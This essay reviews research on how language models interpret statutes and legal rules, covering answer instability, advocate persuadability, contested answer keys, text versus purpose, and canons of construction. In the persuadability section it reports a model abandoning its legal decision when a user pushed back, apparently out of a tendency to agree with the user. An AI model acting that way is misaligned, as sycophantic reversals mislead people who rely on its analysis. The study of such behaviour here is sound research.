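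The match with human answers was moderate at best. For each model and wording, Purushothama and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the model's probability for "covered" to the share of people who said "covered". The best fit, GPT-4 with the plain question, explained 60% of the variation in the human answers. With a cut-off chosen using the human data, GPT-4's probabilities correctly predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

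GPT-4's probabilities were also much more extreme than the split in people's answers. The slope and cut-off of its line imply that only a little over 80% of people typically agreed when GPT-4 put nearly all its probability on "covered", and that about 30% still thought the loss was covered when it put nearly all on "not covered".

One of the worst mismatches suggests that the wording of the question also explains part of the gap. Belinda, a sculptor, fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of *water* from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. People may have noticed that paint isn't water, but GPT-4 was directed to the wrong phrase when it was asked to consider how people understand "internal source", which clearly includes a bathtub.

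Newer models do better. Schneider, who also worked on the insurance study, and Anastasopoulos report in *Speaking of Language* (2026) that the leading commercial models are less sensitive to the form of the question than smaller ones and match human judgments to some extent. They still sometimes give an implausible answer when made to choose between yes and no. Schneider and Anastasopoulos think a judge might use them to brainstorm arguments for and against a reading, as long as she evaluates those arguments herself.

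### The same question, twenty times

A model's answer can change even when the question is not reworded. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeated identical questions to see whether the answers changed. They used 500 decisions of the US federal appeals courts in which two judges had outvoted a third, assuming that a question that divides three experienced judges is hard. OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, with the names changed. The researchers then asked models which party should win.

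They put each question to each model 20 times with the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, at zero. Even at this setting, which many users assume makes answers repeatable, each model gave at least one answer that conflicted with its others on a share of the questions: 10.6% for Claude 3.5, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5 (all 2024 versions). A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight given to the arguments. In a dispute over commercial speech, for example, the same model sometimes found that a restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary" and sometimes that it wasn't.

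This instability seems to be a poor guide to which cases are contestable. If closely balanced law caused it, the models should have wavered on roughly the same questions, but the correlations between them ranged from only 0.12 to 0.18. All 500 questions were hard, though, so asking a question many times and treating divided answers as a sign of unclear law might still separate hard questions from easy ones.

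A model that gives stable answers has not necessarily interpreted the law well. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times to about nine in ten of the questions that had divided the judges. If it presented those answers as what the law plainly requires, it was consistently overconfident. Someone who asks an unstable model only once cannot know whether asking again would produce the opposite answer.

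### When the answer depends on the advocate

A good judge has to be open to persuasion but should not simply side with whoever has the cleverer lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examined how newer models handle this, using 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides of each case, and 20 model configurations acted as judges.

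The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so an advocate whose arguments made no difference would win half the time. They measured persuadability as the distance between an advocate's win rate and one half. If two advocates win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* trials, this distance is |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. They also reported the most lopsided pairing of advocates for each judge model. When the advocates had seen only the facts, the stronger advocate in that pairing won 67% of the time with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 72% with GPT-5.1, 73% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 90% with a DeepSeek chat model.

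A better argument should sometimes win, so these figures don't by themselves show a fault. A decision that depends on which side's arguments come first is harder to excuse. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 11% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 17% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 18%. With no arguments, each of these models gave its usual answer to a case more than 90% of the time. GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, changed its decision in 58% of the reversed trials. It had probably seemed one of the hardest models to persuade only because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

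In another experiment, the models first decided a case without any arguments and then received an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when the argument was part of a fresh question, and 55% of the time when it came as a user's reply to the model's earlier decision. The law and the argument were the same in both versions, so the extra changes probably came from a tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 showed no such effect.

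The study did not run the same tests on human judges, so it can't show whether models are easier to sway than people. It does suggest a check to use with synthetic statutes. After a model answers a question about a core case, the researcher can offer a fluent but bad argument for the opposite answer. A faithful model should keep its answer about the minivan, whatever it says about the toy car.

### Who decides what counts as correct?

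Making models more consistent would fix some of these problems but hide the fact that a word's meaning is disputed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model gives only one reading of a word that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle the matter. They compare it to the US tax authority's online assistant, which asked taxpayers whether an expense was "necessary" and required a yes or no answer. A taxpayer could rely on the result and learn only later that the courts disagreed with it. They argue that the problem would be worse if every model collapsed a word in the same way, because the agreement would make the question look settled.

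A test that accepts only one answer to a contestable question rewards ambiguity collapse. Researchers have drawn on four main sources to decide what the answer key should contain.

The court's decision is the usual reference answer because it is public and authoritative. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compared their models' answers with the actual outcomes and found agreement of 54% for GPT-4o, 53% for Claude 3.5 and 46% for Gemini 1.5. The models agreed with one another 70 to 79% of the time. Agreement near 50% with the courts does not show that the models read poorly, because one judge in each case had defended the losing side, and the court had seen the full record while the models had seen five paragraphs.

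The recorded winner of a case can depend partly on accidents of procedure. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, point out that when a case settles or the loser does not appeal, nobody can know what a higher court would have decided. They call this label indeterminacy, a "label" being the answer attached to a case in a dataset. This problem differs from unclear law, because a case's final outcome can be unknown even when the rule is clear.

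One study used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases and a Grand Chamber of 17 reviews a few. The researchers treated the Grand Chamber's rulings as correct and trained the same type of model with nine ways of handling the Chamber cases. One method accepted the Chamber's result, another discarded those cases, and others relied on the individual judges' votes. For one ordinary case, the model's score for a violation of the right to a fair trial ranged from 0.02 to 0.93 depending on the method. The experiment shows that the choice of method can matter a great deal, but it doesn't identify the best one, because the models predicted poorly overall and the Grand Chamber test set had only 34 cases.

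**Expert agreement.** A researcher can instead ask lawyers and keep the answer they agree on. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) had two legal experts judge whether passages from French court decisions applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. The experts agreed on 66.6% of 1,015 passage-article pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33. Agreement was lower in Suttle and Lillis's study, where two law graduates compared the persuasiveness of arguments. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, with a kappa of 0.12.

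In the French study, a third expert settled the 339 disputed pairs. The resulting key has one answer for every item but does not show which answers were obvious and which needed a tiebreaker. About two thirds of the best system's false alarms, in which it found an article that the key marked as absent, were on disputed pairs, compared with 56% of all the items with a "no" in the key. All ten models showed some excess of false alarms on disputed pairs, which a single accuracy figure would not show. Dropping every disputed item would not help, because it would remove the penumbra of unclear cases from the test.

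Experts may be unreliable judges of which texts are unclear. In *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010) surveyed nearly 1,000 law students about the meaning of statutes. The students' policy preferences strongly influenced whether they said a statute seemed ambiguous to them, but this bias disappeared when they said whether ordinary readers would agree about its meaning. A test writer sorting cases into clear and contestable should therefore ask how other readers would probably interpret the text or, better, collect those readers' own interpretations.

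Collecting many people's answers to the same question preserves the disagreement that a tiebreaker removes. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares people and models on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' typical answers were often close to the human ones but varied far less. On one question, about the detention of immigrants, a randomly chosen model answer would be higher than a randomly chosen human answer about 94% of the time. An answer key with only the average human answer would not capture the difference in spread.

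A distribution of answers shows only how people responded, and some may have skimmed the definition or imagined extra facts. Laypeople are the right group to ask about ordinary meaning, but they have no special knowledge of interpretive method, and a majority can be wrong about what a cross-reference does.

**Disagreement over boundary cases.** Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure how unclear a text is by how much people disagree when they apply it. Each rater says whether a rule permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and the researchers combine the two replies into one number, from 0 for a firm "prohibited" to 1 for a firm "permitted". If the raters' average is *x*, the disagreement on that case is

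4*x*(1 − *x*).

The result is 0 when everyone firmly agrees and 1 when the average is one half. A 90/10 split gives 0.36 and a 60/40 split gives 0.96. The rule's score is the average result over all the cases.

To do this cheaply, Dong and colleagues had GPT-5 invent cases that would comply with one version of a policy but violate another, and had a smaller model answer as 30 imaginary people with different backgrounds. They then compared the method with real people on 20 university speech policies. The rank correlation was 0.48, where 1 would mean that both put the policies in the same order. This is a moderate match, but closer than the one they got by asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was. This comparison used cases based on real controversies, so it tested the imaginary people more than the invented cases.

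The measure can help a test writer find contestable questions, but it doesn't supply the answers. It gives a score of 1 both when half the raters firmly say yes and half firmly say no, and when every rater is unable to decide. In the first case a faithful model should set out two readings, while in the second it may need to explain that the text doesn't address the question. Dong and colleagues can separate the two cases mathematically, and a test writer would need to distinguish them. Scores are comparable only when the cases and raters are the same, so no fixed score marks a text as unclear.

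A narrower solution is to choose a field where lawyers agree on the aim of interpretation. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) does this by testing whether models can identify the term the parties to an agreement would have written. This solution does not work for statutes, because lawyers disagree about the aim of interpreting them as well as about the results.

### Scoring a model against a 60/40 split

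Suppose a researcher uses the distribution of human answers as the answer key. Ravi lives in an eight-metre houseboat that has stood on concrete blocks for ten years, and an invented law requires him to register any "boat" longer than six metres. Of 100 people who read the law, 60 say he must register the houseboat and 40 say he need not. The researcher then asks the model whether Ravi must register it and obtains the model's probability *p* of answering "yes", either from the probabilities it assigns to the first word of its reply or from how often it answers yes over many runs.

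A simple score is the squared distance from the human share, (*p* − 0.6)², where lower is better. The alternative is to treat the majority's "yes" as the only correct answer and use (*p* − 1)².

| Model's probability of "yes" | Distance from the 60/40 split | Distance from the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 1 |

A model that is certain of "yes" scores best under the majority key, although 40 people disagreed, while a model that is as divided as the people were scores best under the split. The researcher could also score the model against each of the 100 people separately and take the average, which is 0.6(1 − *p*)² + 0.4*p*². This equals (*p* − 0.6)² + 0.24. The 0.24 comes from the disagreement among the people, and no model can remove it.

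The human share is an estimate, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points when 100 people are surveyed. With 30, as in the insurance survey, the margin is about 18 points, so a model at 0.5 and one at 0.7 would both be consistent with the result.

More respondents would make the estimate better, but a perfect match still wouldn't show that a model had read the statute. A model that answered 0.6 to every question would score perfectly on this one. So might a model that had learned roughly how people talk about houseboats and ignored the statute. The researcher can test for this by adding a sentence to the statute that defines a boat as "any craft built to float, whether or not it is in use". Ravi's houseboat is then clearly covered, and a faithful reader's probability that it counts as a boat should rise from about 0.6 to nearly 1. If 40 people overlook the new sentence and still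 say no, the model should not match them.

The number also leaves out what Ravi needs to know. If the probability of 0.6 comes from repeated runs, he will ask once, get a firm yes or no, and won't learn that the question is open. A useful reply would explain that the answer depends on whether "boat" refers to what a thing was built to do or what it does now, and that ten years on concrete blocks counts in his favour only on the second reading. To mark that reply as correct, the answer key has to list the readings the text allows and the facts that matter under each.

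## When a rule's text and its purpose point different ways

Ravi's case was hard because nobody could be sure that "boat" described a house on concrete blocks. In other disputes the literal meaning is fairly clear, and the doubt is whether a court should follow it. Roderick Jones, an Australian, applied for Irish citizenship under a statute that required "one year's continuous residence" immediately beforehand. The High Court of Ireland took "continuous" to mean unbroken, so even a day trip abroad would have disqualified him. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading as "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues, 2023) cites the case as an example of judges putting the spirit of a law above its letter, which they do occasionally in many countries.

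### Fuller's reply to Hart

Hart thought the word "vehicle" was enough to keep an ordinary car out of the park. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of a wartime truck that some residents want to put in the park as a memorial. The truck works perfectly, so it looks like a core case of a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller largely accepted the idea of a penumbra but denied that language alone could ever produce a core.

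Fuller argued that some cases feel easy because readers use a rule's purpose without noticing. Whether the council wanted quiet or safety, a noisy car would defeat its aim, so readers don't stop to ask which one it wanted.

He also imagined a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. One man, waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., has fallen asleep sitting upright and is snoring gently. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who frees the passenger and fines the other man has been unfaithful to the law, and he plainly expects the answer no. Reading the statute by its purpose would excuse a man its words cover and punish one they don't.

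Schauer describes "purpose" in Fuller's sense as the aim that a reasonable person might see a presumably reasonable law as serving. Fuller did not mean whatever the drafters intended, so a reader can look for a law's purpose without a record of the debates, but needs some view of what is reasonable.

### The case for each side

In the modern American version of this dispute, purposivists prefer the interpretation that advances a statute's purpose, while textualists hold that judges must follow the enacted text where it is clear. Both say they are deferring to the legislature. According to the Congressional Research Service, they disagree about how to do so, and the problem is sharpest when Congress probably never foresaw the situation in dispute.

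Purposivism is most persuasive when a rule's text and purpose conflict. Legislators write a law to achieve something, choosing its words with familiar situations in mind. If applying those words to an unfamiliar situation would defeat the law's purpose, a judge who follows them anyway is obeying an accident of drafting.

The best textualist answer is that a law's limits may be deliberate. Manning (2006) argues in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?* that legislation is often an awkward compromise, and that legislators can set its limits only through precise wording. Suppose half a council wants to ban all motorboats from a lake, the other half wants no ban, and they settle on banning those above ten horsepower. A judge who extends the ban to a loud eight-horsepower boat "because the purpose was quiet" gives one side what it failed to win in the vote. Textualists can add that people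 who disagree about what is right can still plan around the same words.

The two camps have moved closer together. Manning, himself a textualist, accepts that words have meaning only in context, and notes that sophisticated purposivists also ask what a reasonable person would conclude. Textualists still give priority to evidence of how people use words, while purposivists give priority to evidence of how people solve problems. A judge's camp therefore doesn't always predict the answer. For example, a textualist could let the truck in on the ground that nobody calls a monument a vehicle.

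### Why bare definitions leave purpose nothing to do

A reader uses a rule's purpose by comparing the results of different interpretations. If one interpretation of the park rule would let in noise and another would keep out a memorial, the reader can ask which result the council would have minded. The reader can't make that comparison with the law about infarbers. Even with an added duty, such as a yearly fee for every infarber, the reader still wouldn't know why anyone wanted the law.

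Writing a rule in ordinary words helps readers only a little in working out its purpose. A rule that owners must register any boat longer than six metres might exist to prevent theft, help rescuers or raise money, and those aims could lead to different answers about a boat that never leaves its shed. To test purposive reading, a test writer has to state the purpose in words that the reader can connect with the facts.

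### Four customers in a restaurant

Experiments on this question use a two-by-two design. The researcher writes one rule with a stated purpose, then separately varies whether someone violates its text and whether they defeat its purpose. A common example is a restaurant that forbids dogs so that pets won't disturb the customers. The version below comes from *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026).

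| Customer | Breaks the words? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Vicky brings her noisy pet dog | Yes | Yes |
| Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Paula brings her squawking pet parrot | No | Yes |
| Josh takes a friend to lunch | No | No |

Vicky breaks the rule and Josh doesn't, whether the reader goes by the words, the purpose or some mixture. Their cases can show whether a reader has understood the story, but not how the reader interprets rules. Only Louis's and Paula's cases can show that, because a strict textualist would find that Louis broke the rule and Paula did not, while someone who cared only about purpose would find the reverse.

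### How people answer

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, gave 200 volunteers four rules, about shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. Volunteers called an act a violation in 93% of answers when it broke both the rule's words and its purpose, 62% when it broke only the words, 22% when it broke only the purpose, and 4% when it broke neither. They used both text and purpose but gave the text more weight. The 98 volunteers with some legal training answered much the same way, with 58% when only the words were broken and 25% when only the purpose was.

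Only the rule about vehicles in the park did not fit this pattern. The case meant to violate the rule's text but not its purpose involved a toy car, and most people apparently did not count a toy as a vehicle.

In an earlier part of the study, 272 volunteers judged visitors to a restaurant with a no-dogs rule. They thought a quiet dog in a handbag and a guide dog counted as dogs about equally, and were about equally unlikely to bother anyone. Yet 90% said the quiet dog broke the rule, and only 48% said the guide dog did. The restaurant's stated purpose cannot explain that gap. Sympathy for a blind customer might, and so might knowing that real disability laws often let guide dogs in. A model that excuses the guide dog may likewise be relying on those laws instead of the restaurant's purpose.

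Moral approval matters in other cases too. Flanagan and colleagues gave 127 students on a law course in Ireland rules with either a decent purpose or a wicked one. A king, for instance, sets a speed limit either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. The students' agreement that someone had broken the rule rose by about two points on a seven-point scale when the person's conduct defeated a decent purpose, but by only about a third of a point, which could have been chance, when it defeated a wicked one. The students gave weight to the rule-maker's aim mainly when they approved of it.

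In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022) studied the question at 15 field sites around the world. One of their laws, meant to prevent accidents, punished any driver with a trace of alcohol on the breath. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one driver who had used mouthwash containing alcohol, which violated only the law's text, and another who had taken ecstasy, which violated only its purpose. People tended to favour the letter of the rule over its spirit, though how strongly varied markedly between sites. Legal experts favoured the letter more than laypeople did, a difference that Struchiner and colleagues had not found in their smaller sample.

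In another experiment, participants gained by giving the same answer as a partner they could not talk to, which made them interpret rules more literally. Hannikainen and colleagues suggest that a rule's wording gives people who disagree about its merits an obvious answer to agree on. If so, textualism is partly a way to coordinate, and a person deciding alone needs it less.

### How language models answer

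Earlier work found that models judge such cases much as people do, but the cases were already online, so the models might have memorized them. Nunes and colleagues ran five experiments on 13 models to test whether memorization explained the result.

In January 2025 they gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, four rules with four cases each. Half of the runs used published cases, and the other half used new cases written after the models' training data ended, including those of the four customers above. The models and 115 people judged the same material, rating from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the person in each case had broken the rule.

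Text and purpose both affected every model's ratings, in the new cases as well as the old. Violating a rule's text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old cases but only 2.78 in the new ones, although the researchers had meant the two sets to match. The effect was also smaller in the new cases for all four models. Nunes and colleagues see this as a sign that models can pick up differences too subtle to put into words. The result is suggestive, but the difference in people's ratings was very small, as they acknowledge.

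The second experiment used four newer and cheaper models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a question, and sometimes reversed the rating scale. Text and purpose still affected the models' ratings throughout. The median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was 0.91, and the lowest was 0.78.

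Even a reader who ignores purpose can produce a correlation that high. Someone who goes strictly by the words would answer 100, 100, 0 and 0, and those answers correlate at 0.93 with the four percentages from Struchiner and colleagues (93, 62, 22 and 4). Most of the correlation comes from cases like Vicky's and Josh's, on which everyone agrees. The separate effect of purpose is much better evidence that the models used it.

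Two more experiments tested instructions about time. People who must answer within four seconds give more weight to purpose, and people who must wait 15 seconds give more weight to the text. Telling a model to "reflect 15 seconds" gives it no extra time to think, so the instruction should not affect its answers. It made no difference to GPT-4o or Llama 3.2, but Gemini Pro found a violation in 54% of the text-only cases when told to hurry and 70% when told to wait. Of the four newer models, two changed in the same direction as people, while the other two gave purpose more weight when told to wait. These effects also appeared or disappeared depending on the wording of the system prompt. A test of interpretation should therefore include a few irrelevant instructions to see whether they change the answers.

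The last experiment varied how much reasoning a model could do before answering. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change between low, medium and high settings. Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model GPT-OSS gave somewhat more weight to purpose when they reasoned more. For Sonnet, the effect of violating the rule's text fell from 0.79 to 0.69, where 1 would mean that the text settled every case. A forced pause makes people more literal, but more reasoning did not have that effect on any of the five models.

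The models' answers also varied less than people's. The researchers had chosen each model's temperature to match the human spread as closely as possible, but in the first experiment the typical standard deviation was still 0.57 to 0.70 points for the models, compared with 1.16 for people. For two of the four models, the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models have a general competence in applying rules, which rote memory cannot explain. The evidence supports ruling out rote memory, but it is harder to show that the competence is general, because the new cases keep the structure of the old ones. A service dog replaces a guide dog, and a parrot replaces a monkey. A model that had learned the pattern of the published experiments could apply it to cases this similar.

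### Why matching lay judgment is not enough

The human answers would be a poor standard for legal work, even if a model matched them perfectly. Of the volunteers shown a case where someone broke a rule's text but not its purpose, 62% found a violation. A court required to follow clear text would always find one in such cases, while a court required to excuse harmless breaches never would. A model that copied the volunteers would often be wrong in both courts.

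The volunteers were also mostly judging house rules, and no one had told them what method of interpretation to use. Judges work within a legal system that has expectations about method, and Schauer notes that such systems can differ in how strongly they are committed to the letter of the law. So there is no correct answer to whether Louis broke the rule until someone says which method applies.

### Making the method part of the question

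A test writer can say it. Consider this invented law:

> Section 1. The purpose of this Act is to let people who live beside the pier sleep without noise.
>
> Section 2. No person may moor a boat at the pier between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m.

At 10 p.m. Ana rows up and ties her boat to the pier. Nobody hears her, so she breaks the rule's text without defeating its purpose. At midnight Ravi plays the trumpet on the pier until the whole street is awake, which defeats the purpose but doesn't break the text. The model then receives one of four instructions about how much the rule's purpose may count.

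| Instruction | Is Ana in breach? | Is Ravi in breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the words of section 2, whatever the result | Yes | No |
| Excuse acts that do not harm the purpose, but never go beyond the words | No | No |
| Apply the words, and extend them to acts that defeat the purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Find a breach whenever an act defeats the purpose, and only then | No | Yes |

Each question has one correct answer relative to its instruction, so a program can once again grade the answers. A model that ignores the instruction and always uses the same method will get exactly four of the eight answers right, whichever method it uses. The last instruction is useful because few lawyers would defend it as a way to read a prohibition, so a model is unlikely to follow it by habit.

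There is some evidence that instructions of this kind work. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examined the written principles that developers use to train chatbots, which can be as vague as any statute. In tests on 5,000 scenarios drawn from a collection of chatbot conversations, specifying an interpretive strategy made judgments about whether a rule had been broken more consistent. But consistency doesn't show that the judgments are correct, since interpreters who all overlooked section 1 would also agree with one another.

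To check that a model has read section 1, the test writer can use minimal pairs, which are test items that differ only in the feature under study. Suppose the purpose becomes "to keep the pier clear of boats for the rescue service at night". Ana's silent boat is now in the way, so the answer under the second instruction changes from no to yes, while the answer under the first stays yes. The purpose could also be "to spare the mayor's guests the sight of other people's boats". That is a much worse reason for a law, but Ana's boat defeats it just as surely, so the second instruction again requires a yes. A model that enforces the rescue service's purpose but not the mayor's is deciding by whether it approves of the purpose, as the Irish students did.

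The instruction has to spell out the method, because a label such as "be a textualist" is too vague. *Textualism's Defining Moment* describes the version associated with Justice Antonin Scalia as a search for what an ordinary person would have understood the statute to mean when it was enacted, using standard rules of semantics, definitions and grammar. Each part of that description could matter in a particular case. "Give purpose considerable weight" is also too vague, because it doesn't specify how much weight. With an instruction this vague, a test can only check whether the conclusion moves in the right direction when the facts change. For example, the case against Ravi should not get stronger if he plays more quietly.

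The facts need the same care. If section 1 aimed, for example, both to keep things quiet and to give fair access to moorings, Ana's boat would serve one aim and might defeat the other. The toy car also shows that a test writer and a reader may disagree about what breaks the words of a rule. Test writers could check for this beforehand with the method in *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, which showed people pairs of possible vehicles. Some chose the better example of a vehicle, others the worse violation of the park rule, and others the bigger nuisance. Asking about the words and the nuisance separately would reveal a case in the wrong cell.

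This design tests whether a model can apply a method chosen for it. It cannot show whether the model would know which method an Irish court expects, and in Jones's case two Irish courts disagreed about how literally to read the statute. The test should therefore include some items with no instruction about method. For those, the answer key should accept a reply that the words of section 2 cover Ana's boat, that she disturbed nobody, and that the result depends on whether the court will let the purpose excuse her.

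## Canons of construction

Telling a model to follow the words of section 2 settles Ana's case at the pier because nobody disputes what those words cover. When readers disagree about what a statute's words cover, textualist and purposivist judges both use the canons of construction. *Reading Law* (2012), by Justice Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, describes 57 of them.

### Three groups of canon

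Grammatical canons help a reader decide which words a phrase modifies. Word-association canons help a reader work out the meaning of an unclear word from the words around it. Presumptions supply a default answer when the text leaves doubt.

| Canon | Invented provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Last antecedent** (grammatical): a phrase after a list describes only the last item | "Owners must register any canoe, raft or motorboat longer than six metres." | Ana must register her four-metre canoe |
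| **Series qualifier** (grammatical): the phrase describes every item | The same | Ana need not register it |
| ***Ejusdem generis***, "of the same kind" (word association): general words after specific ones cover only similar things | "Canoes, kayaks, rowing boats and other vessels may enter free." | A car ferry has to pay |
| ***Noscitur a sociis***, "known by its associates" (word association): a word takes its sense from its neighbours | "No shop may sell used sails, anchors or sheets." | "Sheets" means ropes for sails, and the shop may sell bed linen |
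| ***Expressio unius***, "expressing one thing" (presumption): naming some things excludes the rest | "Canoes and kayaks are exempt from the fee." | Ravi has to pay for his rowing boat |
| **Lenity** (presumption): a doubt about a criminal law favours the accused | "It is a crime to moor near the weir." | Ana is not guilty if it is truly doubtful whether she was "near" |

The first two canons lead to opposite conclusions about the same canoe. The US Supreme Court once faced this conflict in a case where years of a man's prison sentence were at stake.

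### Lockhart and the end of a list

Avondale Lockhart pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography. The sentencing guidelines suggested 78 to 97 months in prison, but a federal statute set a minimum of ten years for anyone with an earlier state conviction for one of three kinds of crime: "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". Lockhart's earlier conviction was for sexually abusing his 53-year-old girlfriend. If "involving a minor or ward" described all three crimes, the ten-year minimum did not apply to him.

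Six justices held that it described only the last crime, so the minimum applied. In the majority opinion, available on FindLaw, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a baseball manager asking his scouts for a defensive catcher, a quick-footed shortstop, or a pitcher from last year's champions. The scouts would look for the pitcher only on that team and for the other two anywhere. She also pointed out that the three crimes closely matched the headings of a federal chapter on sexual abuse, which covers adult victims as well as children.

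Justice Elena Kagan (2016), in *Lockhart v. United States*, dissented with one colleague. She imagined a friend hoping to meet "an actor, director, or producer involved with the new Star Wars movie". An actor from some other film would not do. Kagan accepted that the last-antecedent rule applies when the items are too different for the phrase to fit them all, as when the friend wants to meet a president, a Supreme Court justice, or an actor involved with Star Wars. But the three crimes were alike, so she thought the statute's phrase described each of them.

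The justices also disagreed about the canon against readings that make words redundant. Sotomayor objected that on Kagan's reading the third crime would include the first two. Kagan replied that the majority's reading was just as repetitive, because the second crime would include the other two. Kagan would have given Lockhart the benefit of any remaining doubt under the rule of lenity. The majority held that lenity applies only when the other canons fail to produce a satisfactory reading, and that here they had produced one.

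Both sides in Lockhart argued as textualists, although Kagan also cited a Senate report. LawProse's *Last-Antecedent Canon vs. Series-Qualifier Canon*, a short lesson for lawyers, ranks both opinions among the most textualist the Court has ever issued. Shaikh (2017) observes that the dissenters took the same plain-language approach as the majority and reached the opposite result. A model instructed to "be a textualist" could therefore follow that instruction and decide the case either way.

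### Yates and the choice of a class

In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court of the United States divided five to four over whether a law against destroying evidence applied to fish. A federal officer found undersized grouper on John Yates's fishing boat and told Yates to keep them until he reached port, but Yates had his crew throw them overboard. Prosecutors charged him under a law, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation.

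Yates won with the votes of five justices. Four used the word-association canons to conclude that a "tangible object", listed alongside records and documents, must be something people use to record or preserve information. The fifth, Samuel Alito, reached the same result on narrower grounds, but he also thought the object had to be "something similar to records or documents".

Kagan, dissenting again, wrote, "A 'tangible object' is an object that's tangible." She added that even the word-association canons did not help Yates. Records and documents store information, but they also serve as evidence, as a fish can, and evidence is what matters in a law about obstructing investigations.

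*Ejusdem generis* limits a general term to a class, but the reader has to choose the class. Records and documents have more than one thing in common, so both sides could apply the canons competently and still disagree.

### Which canons work with made-up words

Grammatical canons can apply to words that mean nothing. Suppose an owner must register "any portle or frestes that is zorven", and Ana owns a portle that is not zorven. She must register it if "that is zorven" describes only the frestes, but not if it describes both. Lockhart's case raised the same question, and a reader can recognize it here without knowing what the invented words mean.

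Kagan's exception depends on whether the final phrase makes sense for every item, and nobody can say whether a portle could be zorven. The made-up words raise a real question about which reading is better but remove much of the evidence a judge would use to answer it. A nonce statute can therefore test whether a model applies a grammatical canon it has been given, but it is a poor test of whether the model can choose one.

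Word-association canons need words with ordinary meanings. If a fee applies to "portles, frestes and other items", a reader cannot tell whether a spoon is the same kind of thing. The test writer could define portles and frestes as types of boat, but the shared class would then come from the ordinary word "boat".

Presumptions can be applied with less knowledge of what the words mean. If portles and frestes are exempt from a fee, a program that treats the list as complete can work out that a murgle is not exempt. Lenity requires only that the law be criminal and its meaning be in doubt, so if the law punished owners who failed to register, the doubt about "that is zorven" would count in Ana's favour.

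### Does every canon have an opposite?

In 1950 the American law professor Karl Llewellyn published a list of 28 canons, each with a counter-canon that a lawyer could use to "parry" it. Under one canon, naming some things excludes others, but under its counter-canon, a statute may name a few cases only as examples. Another canon requires judges to give effect to every word, but its counter-canon lets them ignore words that the drafters put in by mistake. Llewellyn argued that a canon cannot decide a case if another respectable canon supports the opposite result, so lawyers have to persuade the judge by other means, chiefly by showing that their reading makes good sense of the situation. Schneider and Anastasopoulos report that some scholars still consider the canons malleable enough to support any outcome.

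Scalia replied that many of Llewellyn's paired canons do not conflict. The second canon in a pair often states when the first gives way, and a canon can still be evidence of meaning even if stronger evidence can outweigh it.

*Lockhart* partly supports each of them. As Llewellyn would have predicted, the canons did not determine the winner, but they did limit the dispute. A phrase after a list of three crimes could in principle describe any one or more of them, which gives seven possible readings. The justices defended only two, though ordinary grammar excludes most of the other five without a canon. Even so, both sides had to argue about the same few things, such as how similar the crimes were and which reading left more words redundant. The Supreme Court also hears an unusually large share of the disputes in which canons conflict, so its cases make the canons look weaker than they are in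 everyday use.

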